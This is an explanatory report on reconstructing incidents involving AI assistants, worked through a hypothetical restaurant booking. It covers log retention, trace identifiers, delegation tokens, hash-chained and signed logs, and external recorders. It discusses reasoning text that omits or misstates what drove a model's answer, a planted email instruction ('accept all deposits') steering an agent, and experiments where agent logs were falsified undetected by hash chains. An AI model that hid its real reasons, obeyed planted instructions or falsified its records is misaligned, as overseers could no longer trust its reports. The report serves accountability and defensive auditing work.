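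Google's terms depend on which of its services the platform uses. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as of February 2026, Google kept prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days and used those logs only to enforce its policies. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate set of logs for developers. These are on by default for some calls and last up to 55 days, but developers can save chosen entries in a dataset with no set time limit.

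On Google Cloud, its service for larger businesses, Google generally logs prompts to its own models only if a classifier detects suspicious activity. It can keep them for up to 90 days, although customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that customers can log requests and responses themselves, but have to turn this on.

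Google Cloud also sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it logs all prompts and responses for the most advanced ones for up to 30 days. An investigator would therefore need to find out which company ran the model as well as which company made it.

### What is left on day 45

Suppose the user made the restaurant request on October 20 and complains on December 4, which is day 45. The vendor's copy of events 4 and 9 would depend on the arrangement:

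| Arrangement | Prompts and answers on December 4 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default settings | Abuse logs normally gone; stored responses possibly gone |
| OpenAI API with the Conversations feature | Available unless someone has deleted them |
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Gone unless flagged |
| Gemini API | In Google's abuse logs until December 14; also in the developer's logs if they were on |
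| Google Cloud, Google's own models | Probably none, unless flagged or the platform turned on logging |
| OpenAI or Anthropic with ZDR | None, apart from the exceptions for flagged content |

Even if Google still has its abuse logs, the user may not be able to get them, because Google's customer is the platform, not the user. The platform could check the developer's logs itself, so those logs are more likely to help.

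Most of the device's records would be gone by then too. Apple's privacy report, for example, goes back only seven days. The booking company presumably still has the payment in its accounts, the user has a card statement, and the message to the wrong Sam is probably still on the phone, so the user can prove that the charge and the message happened. Most of the evidence of why they happened is in events 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and by day 45 it may exist only if the platform kept its own full log.

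### Keeping a history of models and settings

Prompts are bulky and often private, but a record of which model and settings were in use is small and much less sensitive. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a trail that includes this information. It covers a model's whole life cycle, from the choice of training data to incidents after release. The design has three layers:

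- **Capture.** Small pieces of code called emitters report events such as a training run, an evaluation or a change of settings. Each event has identifiers for the model, the dataset or the deployment, so that people can match related events later.
- **Store.** The events go into an append-only, tamper-evident log.
- **Use.** Auditors check that the log is intact, pick out the events for one model or period, and export them as evidence.

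Human decisions go into the same log as the technical events. An approval might record who allowed a model's release, why, and for which users. A waiver records an exception to the normal controls and how long it lasts. Because decisions and events are logged in one sequence, an auditor could see that a model went live on Tuesday but nobody approved it until Thursday.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for this with an invented bank. Its chatbot, BankGPT, uses another company's model, which the bank trained further on its own customer service transcripts. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable.

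If a bank's chatbot gave bad advice, a transcript would show the advice but not whether the chatbot was running as the bank had approved it. Investigators would also need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were in use at the time, which customers had access, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. At many organisations, this information is scattered across software tools, configuration files and emails. An audit trail would let the bank look it up by date. The trail records the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to work out why the chatbot gave that advice.

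The same kind of history would help explain why the assistant chose the wrong Sam. Suppose the platform's instructions to the model included "If two contacts match, ask the user" until October 18, when an engineer removed the line because users were complaining about too many questions. The prompt from October 20 wouldn't show that a line had been removed. The configuration history would show who removed it and who approved the change. Keeping that history past day 45 would take little storage, since a company might change its settings a few times a week but handle millions of requests a day.

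Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that the design is practical. A developer can connect it to a training script with a few lines of code, and staff can enter approvals and waivers by typing commands. Another component records how long each request to a running model takes, along with a hash of the request and of the response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code.

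If a vendor kept a prompt's hash after deleting the prompt, a platform could later show that its own copy matched what the vendor had received. Anthropic already keeps hashes briefly for its cache diagnostics feature, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Keeping them for a year would presumably take little space, but someone can work out a very short or predictable prompt by guessing the text and checking it against the hash.

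The library is a proof of concept and the bank is imaginary, so neither shows how well the trail would work in a real investigation. The design also doesn't log an assistant's tool calls, and its approvals cover decisions such as releasing a model, not charging a customer's card. Its standard fields identify the model and the deployment but not the user's request, although a developer could add that under "details". The platform would still need its own log of the call at event 5 of the restaurant request.

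### Does reasoning text explain a choice?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. At event 9, this might include "There are two Sams. The user messaged Sam Lee yesterday, so they probably mean him." This seems like ideal evidence because it comes before the answer, unlike an explanation that the user asks for afterwards.

Vendors often don't show a model's reasoning text in full. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary. OpenAI cited the user experience, its wish to monitor the raw text, and competitive advantage. Competitors could use the full text to train their own models. OpenAI also argued that for monitoring to work, it must not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, so the raw text may not be fit to show users. The vendor may therefore be the only company that can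 keep the full text.

Researchers have found that this text often leaves out what influenced the answer. In a common experiment, they put a hint in the prompt, look for cases where the model's answer relied on it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint only 1–20% of the time. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models whose scores for faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

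An instruction planted in an email is similar to one of these hints. If the restaurant's email contained "accept all deposits" and the reasoning text didn't mention it, the omission would be only weak evidence that the line had no effect.

The reasoning text can also give a misleading reason for a model's choice. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it said it chose the show because it was a big hit. The paper classes this as unfaithful reasoning with a missing cause.

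Reasoning text seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this, and later work showing that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the text's influence on the answer to the task's difficulty. Choosing between two contacts is easy, so a model might not need written reasoning to do it.

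*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests testing whether a statement in the reasoning mattered by replacing it with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. An investigator could change "The user messaged Sam Lee yesterday" to "The user has never messaged Sam Lee" and let the model continue. If it still chose Sam Lee, yesterday's message probably wasn't the reason.

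Vendors may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning, though it is unclear how well the gains last through further training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators of whether people can rely on the reasoning text for monitoring. An investigator could then check how far to trust the reasoning of the model that picked Sam, if someone had recorded the model's version.

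The reasoning text is worth keeping, but counterfactual experiments test a suspected cause more directly. *Would this change your answer?* uses this method, which changes something and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. An investigator could run the original prompt 100 times, then remove "accept all deposits" from the email and run it another 100 times. If the model accepted a deposit in 60 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second, the line almost certainly made a difference. This test requires the full prompt and access to the same model version, and by day 45 the investigator may have neither.

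## Joining the records of several companies to reconstruct an incident

Suppose all four companies kept full records of the restaurant request and gave them to one investigator. The logs use different formats, clocks and numbering, and each covers thousands of other customers. The investigator has to find the entries for this request and put them in order before working out who made a mistake.

### How a trace identifier works

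The usual solution is a trace identifier, a code that travels with a request from company to company:

1. The device creates a long random code when the request begins.
2. Each company that passes work on includes the code in its call, together with the number of the event that made the call.
3. Each company stores the code beside every event, along with the event's own number and that of its parent, the event that directly triggered it.

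All ten events in the restaurant request would then have the same trace identifier, and their parents might look like this:

| Event | Held by | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech | Device maker | None |
| 2. Calendar | Device maker | 1 |
| 3. Context sent to model | Assistant platform | 2 |
| 4. Plan | Model vendor | 3 |
| 5. Call to booking app | Assistant platform | 4 |
| 6. Contact with restaurant | App developer | 5 |
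| 7. Deposit | App developer | 6 |
| 8. Lookup of "Sam" | Assistant platform | 4 |
| 9. Choice of Sam | Model vendor | 8 |
| 10. Message sent | Device maker | 9 |

The investigator can start with the charge on the card statement. The booking company looks up the charge and finds its trace identifier, and the other three companies search their logs for the same identifier. The investigator then follows the parent events back from event 7 to the call, the plan and the user's words. The message to the wrong Sam is on a branch that splits off at event 4, so the two mistakes may be unrelated, unless both came from a bad plan.

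The deposit's parent event is also useful evidence. If it is event 6, the app charged the card after contacting the restaurant, which fits the explanation that the restaurant required a deposit. If it is event 5, the app charged the card as soon as the assistant called it. But the app's developer chooses which event to record as the parent, so the other companies may want more proof.

### When the app drops the identifier or the clocks disagree

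If the booking app ignores the code, its log will still contain the booking and the charge, but only under the app's own numbers. The investigator then has to match them to the platform's call by account, restaurant and time, which is usually enough for a single booking. But in the platform's invented log, the software sent the same call at 18:01:44 and again at 18:02:00 because the app hadn't replied to the first. Both calls have the same account, restaurant and party size, so the investigator could tell which one led to the deposit only by the time.

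Times from different companies may not be comparable. Suppose the booking company's clock is about 90 seconds slow, and its log shows the charge at 18:00:31. If investigators didn't correct for this, the app would appear to have charged the card more than a minute before the assistant first contacted it, as though the user had booked by hand.

The identifiers would let the investigator correct the booking company's timestamps. Suppose the parent links connect the charge to the second call, which the platform sent at 18:02:00 and the app answered at 18:02:02. If the app charges the card before it replies, the charge happened between those times. The booking company's clock was therefore 89 to 91 seconds behind the platform's, and the investigator can shift the company's other entries from that evening forward by the same amount.

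Even a company that supports trace identifiers can lose them partway through a request. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says this commonly happens in background tasks and job queues, when formats don't match, and when intermediary servers strip out the identifier. If the booking company confirms tables immediately but queues card charges for later, the identifier could be lost at event 7.

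### The standard formats

All four companies have to write the code in the same way. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the same consortium as PROV, defines a short line of text called "traceparent". Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the MCP specification, gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
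| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace identifier, the same for the whole request |
| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The event that made this call, which becomes the parent of the next one |
| `01` | A flag showing that the caller may have kept a record |

The trace identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. Companies can therefore generate identifiers at random without checking whether anyone else has used them.

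The flag in the last part exists because engineers mostly use traces to find slow or broken software, and a sample is enough for that. If each of the four companies independently kept a random 10% of its traces, only one request in 10,000 would have a complete trail. If they all followed the flag, one in ten would, which still leaves nine in ten without one. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* describes another field, "tracestate", that can carry a sampling threshold to help companies make consistent choices about which traces to keep. For an audit trail, the sensible choice is to keep every request that spends money or contacts someone.

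A third field, "baggage", carries information about the request. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes server software, proposes using it for two identifiers, one for the user who delegated authority and one for the agent doing the work. The user's identifier can be disguised if necessary.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies software that creates these codes, passes them on and exports the records, which it calls spans. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for fields such as the agent, the tool, the model requested and the model that answered. Without common names, one company might store the model under "model" and another under "llm_version", and an investigator would have to match these names before searching. Some of this matching is still necessary because monitoring products adopted other conventions, such as OpenInference,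 before OpenTelemetry's existed.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have no specific field for recording that the user approved the deposit, so a booking company could follow them and still leave out the one fact in dispute.

### What MCP specifies

MCP's July 2026 release specified where this information goes in a tool call and reserved the names traceparent, tracestate and baggage for it. Some developers were already using those names, but traces would break if others picked different ones, according to the MCP proposal behind the change. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) described a single trace that starts in the assistant and follows a call through the tool's server to whatever that server calls next. For the restaurant request, that trace could cover events 5, 6 and 7, and even the restaurant's own software.

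The trace fields in an MCP request are optional, so a request without a traceparent is valid. The rules apply only to the traceparent's format when one is included. By contrast, every request must state its protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that doesn't.

MCP requires every request to have an ID, but that ID is a poor way to match records between companies. It only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a platform could reuse the same ID thousands of times a day. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the platform has to retry the call as a new request with a new ID. Someone matching logs by request ID would then see two unrelated calls instead of one booking and its retry.

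The release also removed MCP's sessions, which had let a server group the calls in one conversation. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, points out that any of a company's servers may now handle any call, so no single component sees the whole interaction. Developers who need continuity can have a tool create a reference, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. This could incidentally help investigators, because a booking number that appears as an ordinary input in both companies' logs would let them match those calls even if the app had ignored the trace identifier. It wouldn't help with the first call, which is made before the number exists.

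MCP's provisions for logging are weaker than those for tracing, and the July release deprecated them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server could send log messages to the assistant only for requests that enabled them, and even then sending them was optional. The messages also couldn't include personal identifying information, so an entry naming the customer who paid a deposit would have broken the rules. The feature, which was for debugging, will stay in the specification for at least a year, but the project now recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records.

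Duraphe, a software engineer writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argued in September that MCP still lacks built-in standards for logging and tracing (*The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*). The criticism is fair for logging but a bit harsh on tracing, which has a standard that nobody is required to use.

The official software kits don't require developers to store trace data. Kludex (2026), a developer of the Python kit, added code that creates a span when the assistant sends a call and another when the server handles it, but the software records these spans only if the developer sets up somewhere to send them. The Ruby kit passes the codes to the tool unchanged and leaves the rest to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. A small developer could therefore install an up-to-date kit, receive a valid trace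 identifier with every booking, and store none of them.

That would fit with what the security company Bishop Fox described before the July release. It found that most MCP servers logged either nothing or just a tool's name and a time.

### Who keeps the trail together

Someone has to make sure that every system keeps the codes intact and passes them on. The obvious candidate is whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that decides which agent or tool gets each piece of work. For the restaurant request, that is the assistant platform. It connects to the device, the model and the app, so it can pass the same code to all of them. It can also test each app before listing it, by sending a booking with a known code and asking the developer to produce the matching entries.

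A gateway could do some of this for developers who don't. IBM's ContextForge, which sits between assistants and tools, reads the incoming trace identifier, adds its own event as a child, and passes the identifier to the next server. The gateway still wouldn't record the deposit, because it is outside the booking company's systems.

How much the platform can demand depends on its relationship with the app. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, but none can directly control the others. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The report is about agents dealing with other agents, but the distinction also works for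 assistants and apps.

Oak Ridge's printer was in the first situation. An app in a platform's store is in the second, where the platform can admit only apps that keep trace identifiers and remove any that drop them. A booking through the restaurant's public website is in the third, where the platform can send the identifier but can't require the restaurant to keep it.

Giving the platform this job is awkward because the platform may itself be at fault. It could keep everyone's events in order and still leave out its own blocked attempts. Siddique similarly argues that traces in general contain what each operator's system reported, so they are only as trustworthy as those operators.

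### Who authorised each step

A complete trace would show that the booking call came from the user's request, but not that the user had allowed the assistant to make the call. Showing permission requires a delegation record, which is evidence of who authorised an action, through which intermediaries and within what limits.

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. Authority should start with the user and can only shrink as it passes down. They keep authority separate from information, which can come from anywhere. The model may read "accept all deposits" in an email from the restaurant, but the restaurant has no authority to spend the user's money. A good record would therefore show where an instruction came from and whether that source was entitled to give it.

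In practice, software can carry authority in tokens, which are small signed files that a company checks before it acts. An internet standard called RFC 8693 describes how to exchange one token for another that is more limited. For the restaurant request, the chain might look like this:

| Field | Platform's token | Booking app's token | Reservation service's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | The user | The user | The user |
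| Acting now | The assistant | The assistant | The booking app |
| Acted earlier | – | – | The assistant |
| Allowed to | Read the calendar, book tables, send messages | Book tables | Reserve one table |
| Expires | 19:00 | 18:10 | 18:05 |

The reservation service has never dealt with the user, but its token names the user and both intermediaries. If each company saves its token with the trace identifier, an investigator can see what authority that company had when it acted. None of these tokens allows a payment, so the booking company couldn't cite one as permission for the deposit.

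It might not need to, since it can charge the saved card without showing anyone a token. Nian and colleagues note a related limit, that proposals for agent tokens cover only the moment of authorisation and not what happens during the rest of the task.

In its November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that MCP's authorisation is designed for a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who isn't there. Existing servers often rely on pasted API keys or long-lived tokens. If the user and two agents share a key, the log shows the same key for all three.

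Agent identity and delegation are now among the project's five priorities, and the planned work includes token exchange under RFC 8693. The group may also look at ways to prove that a person was present, which would help settle whether the user or the assistant accepted something. The next release is due on March 30, 2027. The roadmap does not list audit trails, although work outside the listed priorities can still be included.

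Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources for deployments that could trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They concluded that few documented deployments do all three reliably from end to end.

### Applying a signed mandate to the deposit

Payments need a more specific record than a general permission such as "allowed to book tables". Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what a user has agreed to in digitally signed statements called mandates. In the original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for an exact purchase at an exact price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

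If the disputed deposit was $40, the mandate could change the case considerably:

| What the investigator finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| A cart mandate for the table and a $40 deposit | The user's key approved this charge |
| A cart mandate for the table at $0 | The charge went beyond the approval |
| An intent mandate allowing deposits up to $25 | The assistant could agree to a deposit, but not this one |
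| No mandate | Nobody has signed proof of approval |

The $0 mandate would especially help the user, who would otherwise have to prove that they never agreed to the extra $40. The booking company received the same mandate, so it has to explain the difference.

A missing mandate is weaker evidence, because a company that charges saved cards under its own terms might never ask for one. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the user read the screen before approving it.

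For companies that don't use payment mandates, MCP offers a simpler option. A tool can now stop partway through a call and return a question, such as "This restaurant charges a $40 deposit. Accept?" The assistant gets an answer and includes it when it sends the call again. If the platform and the booking company both log the exchange, each has a copy of the question and the answer. The booking company would still have to trust the platform's word that the answer came from the user and not from the model.

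### Does a complete log show who was at fault?

Even with a complete record of all ten events in order, including their inputs, approvals and tokens, the investigator may find it hard to tell which step caused the problem.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could use logs to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and only 14.2% for the step.

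Those models are well out of date, and current ones would very likely do better. The gap between the two scores still matters because a log can suggest which company to complain to without showing what it did wrong. Nian and colleagues (2026) still regard working out who caused an outcome across a chain of agents as largely an open problem. One reason they give is that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The parent links in the restaurant trace have the same weakness.

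The definition of a decisive step can also fail when there are two faults. Suppose the model's plan wrongly accepted deposits, and the booking app had a bug that charged everyone a deposit regardless of the setting. Correcting only one of these faults wouldn't have prevented the charge, because the other would still have caused it. Neither step therefore counts as decisive, even though the platform and the booking company both got something wrong.

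Better logs can show that both faults existed, but someone still has to decide how to divide the $40. That decision depends on contracts, the law and what each company could reasonably have been expected to check. I expect most real disputes over small sums to end with one company refunding the money before anyone decides how to split it.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes the investigator has only the text that the agents produced. A company might paste the agents' report into an email and lose the record of which agent wrote which paragraph.

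*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a method that hides each agent's identity in the wording of the text it writes. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its odds of choosing particular words. An auditor with the keys can later test each passage for each agent's pattern.

In a simple version, an agent's key marks half of all tokens as favoured, and the software raises their share of the agent's writing from 50% to 65%. A passage of 400 tokens would then contain about 260 favoured tokens if the agent wrote it and about 200 if anyone else did. Random variation would rarely change either count by more than about 20, so the auditor could be confident whether the agent wrote the passage. In a message of ten tokens, the expected difference is only one or two, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

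Nian and colleagues report results for teams of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees. In normal conditions, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages well, with similarity scores of 0.912 to 0.949. It didn't recover which agents had communicated with each other.

When Nian and colleagues removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%. They call this "non-trivial", and the methods they compared it with reached at most 4.17%. But picking one of four to six agents at random would be right about 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison methods scored far below that, so the measure may require more than naming the right agent, and the result could be better than the comparison with chance suggests. Even so, a method that is wrong about three times in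 four is of little use for assigning blame.

The method also has to be in place before the incident, since nobody can add the pattern to text that already exists. It would do little for the restaurant request, because the message to Sam is probably too short to test and the deposit is a card payment with no generated text in it.

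## Showing that records were not altered or left out

The company with the best record of an incident may also be at fault. In the restaurant request, only the booking company has a log of the deposit, and it might have to refund the $40 because of what the log shows. An employee could add "approved by user" to the entry before anyone asked to see it. The platform has a similar conflict of interest over the message to the wrong Sam, because its log might show that it passed only one of the two contacts to the model.

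Although most companies probably wouldn't forge a log over $40, a user can't tell whether a log has been edited, and an honest company can't easily prove that it left its log alone.

### Four grades of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection against alteration from 0 to 3. The last column below shows what each grade would mean for a booking company that runs its own log.

| Grade | Protection | What the booking company could still do |
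|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Nothing reveals an edit | Change the deposit entry |
| 1. Append-only | The system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries | Switch off the restriction, then change the entry |
| 2. Hash-chained | A code links each entry to the one before | Change the entry and recalculate the codes |
| 3. Signed | A digital signature lets outsiders check entries without relying on the original system | Change the entry and sign it again |

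The higher grades protect well against outsiders, because a hacker who gets into the database but doesn't have the signing key can't produce a valid signature for an altered entry. The booking company does have the key and could sign an altered entry itself, so a signature mainly shows that the company stands by this version of its log.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash (its short code) from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

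h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. halo-record, an open-source recorder for AI agents, starts with 64 zeros. Suppose the booking company's log has three entries (the hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones):

| Entry | Contents | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received the booking call, "accept deposit" set to no | H(entry 1, 0000) | 7c1e |
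| 2 | Charged a $40 deposit, approval "none" | H(entry 2, 7c1e) | a904 |
| 3 | Replied "table booked" | H(entry 3, a904) | 52bf |

Someone then changes the approval in entry 2 from "none" to "user". Recalculating that entry's hash now gives 0d63 instead of a904. The editor could replace a904 with 0d63, but entry 3's hash depends on a904, so the mismatch would move to entry 3. If the editor also recalculates entry 3's hash, the log has a new, consistent chain: 7c1e, 0d63, e81a.

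Anyone who edits a record in a hash chain must recalculate every later hash, which is easy for whoever runs the log. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds to add a chained record in memory. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a second.

The rebuilt chain ends in e81a, not 52bf. If the booking company had already given 52bf to an outside party, the mismatch would reveal the edit. halo-record calls this outside party a witness and sends it only the number of records and the latest hash.

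The witness has to be someone the customer has reason to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to lodge a hash, including trusted timestamping services, public logs and blockchains, and warns that a log in the operator's own domain still requires people to trust the operator. Timing also matters, because if the booking company lodges a hash only at midnight, it has almost six hours to rewrite its record of what happened at 18:02.

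The number of records is included because someone could also delete entries from the end. If entry 3 is deleted, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a signed chain. The checks caught changes to an entry's time, tool, model or inputs, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded the chain's expected length.

Hash chains can also raise false alarms. The documentation for waxseal, another open-source logging tool, describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hash calculation without marking the version change. Every old entry then failed the check, as if someone had tampered with it.

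### Proving one entry among a million

To check the deposit entry against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator also needs every later entry, and most of those belong to other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

If the tree has four entries, A to D, the company can prove that B is in it by supplying B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The investigator hashes B, combines the result with A's hash, combines that with the C–D hash, and checks that the answer equals the root.

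Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The booking company could prove that the deposit entry was in its log without showing anyone else's booking.

The investigator still needs to know that the root is the real one. Certificate Transparency deals with this problem for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. It puts certificates in public, append-only logs built as Merkle trees, so a website's owner can look for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name. Another type of proof shows that a later version of a log still contains everything in an earlier version.

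*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) explains that a log gives a signed promise to add a certificate within a set time, and that auditors can later find broken promises. Some newer public logs also have independent witnesses sign the root, which makes it harder for the operator to show one version of the log to a customer and another to an investigator.

Booking records are too private to publish like certificates, but a company could publish only the roots, or encrypt the entries before publishing them. It could also delete personal data without breaking the proofs. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that can still be verified after the operator erases the contents of old entries.

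### Events that never entered the log

Chains and trees protect only the entries they contain. If the booking company's software had charged the card without writing entry 2, its chain would link the call directly to the reply and pass every check.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger signatures can't show whether an operator left records out. An agent might send two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. Or it might send those two and an unapproved third, which its operator leaves out of the log. The log, its signatures and any hashes stored elsewhere would be identical in both cases, so nobody who has only these records can establish that a person approved every email.

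An independent record could distinguish the two versions. Zhao gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log passes its checks and contains three emails, but the server that handles all outgoing mail shows four from the agent's account. Even so, a person using the same account could have sent the fourth.

Disproving such a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals disproves "a person approves every email", while supporting the claim requires evidence that no emails are missing from the records. Similarly, if the user's card statement shows the $40 deposit and a complete list of approvals does not, the two would disprove a claim that the booking company never charges without approval.

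*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a hash chain protects a log when the software writes a false record from the start. The researchers added a chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made Aider's software leave a model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate record that the researchers kept outside Aider revealed the falsification every time.

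Records are also left out by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected a call's inputs.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small, plausible change to each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none had a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

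### Sequence numbers and saving before acting

Numbering log entries is a simple way to reveal some omissions. If a log goes from 41 to 43, entry 42 is missing. But numbering doesn't reveal events that were never logged, or entries deleted by an operator who then rebuilds the chain and renumbers it.

Numbers are more useful if another company assigns them. If the platform numbers its calls to the booking app, the booking company's log should contain every number. A missing number would mean that a call got lost or that someone left it out of the log. This wouldn't help with the deposit, because the app charged the card itself and the platform had no call to number.

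Crashes cause a different kind of omission. A database can report that it has saved an entry before the entry reaches the disk, and a crash in between would lose the entry. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The service saves each decision in a hash chain before it answers, and if it can't save the decision, it doesn't return it.

Shaw deliberately caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the agent's software was in the chain. For comparison, Shaw also set the database to confirm entries before they reached the disk. In five runs, crashes destroyed the entries for seven decisions that the software had already received, but every chain still passed verification.

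This method can leave the opposite error, because an entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the call ran. The service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent's software, and another 4,548 arrived after the software had stopped waiting.

The operator also has to choose what happens when the service can't respond. By default, the product that Shaw tested lets the call proceed and records the gap. An assistant platform could reasonably do this for a calendar lookup, but it should probably block a payment.

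### Receipts for events 5 and 7

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works roughly like this:

1. The agent calls the service with an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. For a personal assistant, the owner would be the user.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
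3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and sends it to a public Merkle log.
4. The owner searches the log for receipts that carry the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

At event 5, the booking company receives the platform's call, so its receipt would contain a hash of that call. Suppose the platform's copy has "accept deposit" set to no. If the copy's hash matches the one in the receipt, the booking company can't credibly claim it received permission for a deposit. If the hashes differ, either company may be at fault, because the platform could have edited its copy or the booking company could have signed a false hash.

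Event 7 is harder because the booking company is now acting, so its receipt would only be its own account of the charge. The independent party is the payments company that received the request for $40, and its signed receipt could show the amount, the time and who asked.

Sello as designed probably wouldn't lead the user to that receipt. Because the booking company can charge the saved card without the assistant's token, the payments company would have neither the user's encryption key nor the token reference that the user searches for. Unless the booking company passed the token on, the user would have to rely on the card statement. The statement and the receipt from event 5 would still make a strong case, because together they would show that deposits were refused in the call and that the card was charged afterward anyway.

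The receipts require little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to check it, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes.

The set of receipts may still be incomplete. The public log's operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others, and the user could not tell from the first ten that any were missing. A user can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log or by having services send receipts to several logs. A service could also sign false receipts to help the agent's operator, and an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. The more immediate problem is that no services had adopted Sello when Figuera published the paper in mid-2026.

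### Recording outside the agent's control

Dai and colleagues exposed Aider's 28 false logs without needing signed receipts from other services. They placed one recorder between the agent's software and the model, and another where the software starts programs and changes files, then compared this outside record with the agent's own log. Anything missing from the agent's log was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or a change.

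In their strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because an agent's last tool result never goes back to the model.

An operator who controls the outside record could edit it too. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in the strictest test, and every copy matched exactly. The same comparison could help an assistant platform's users if the vendor has not deleted its copies.

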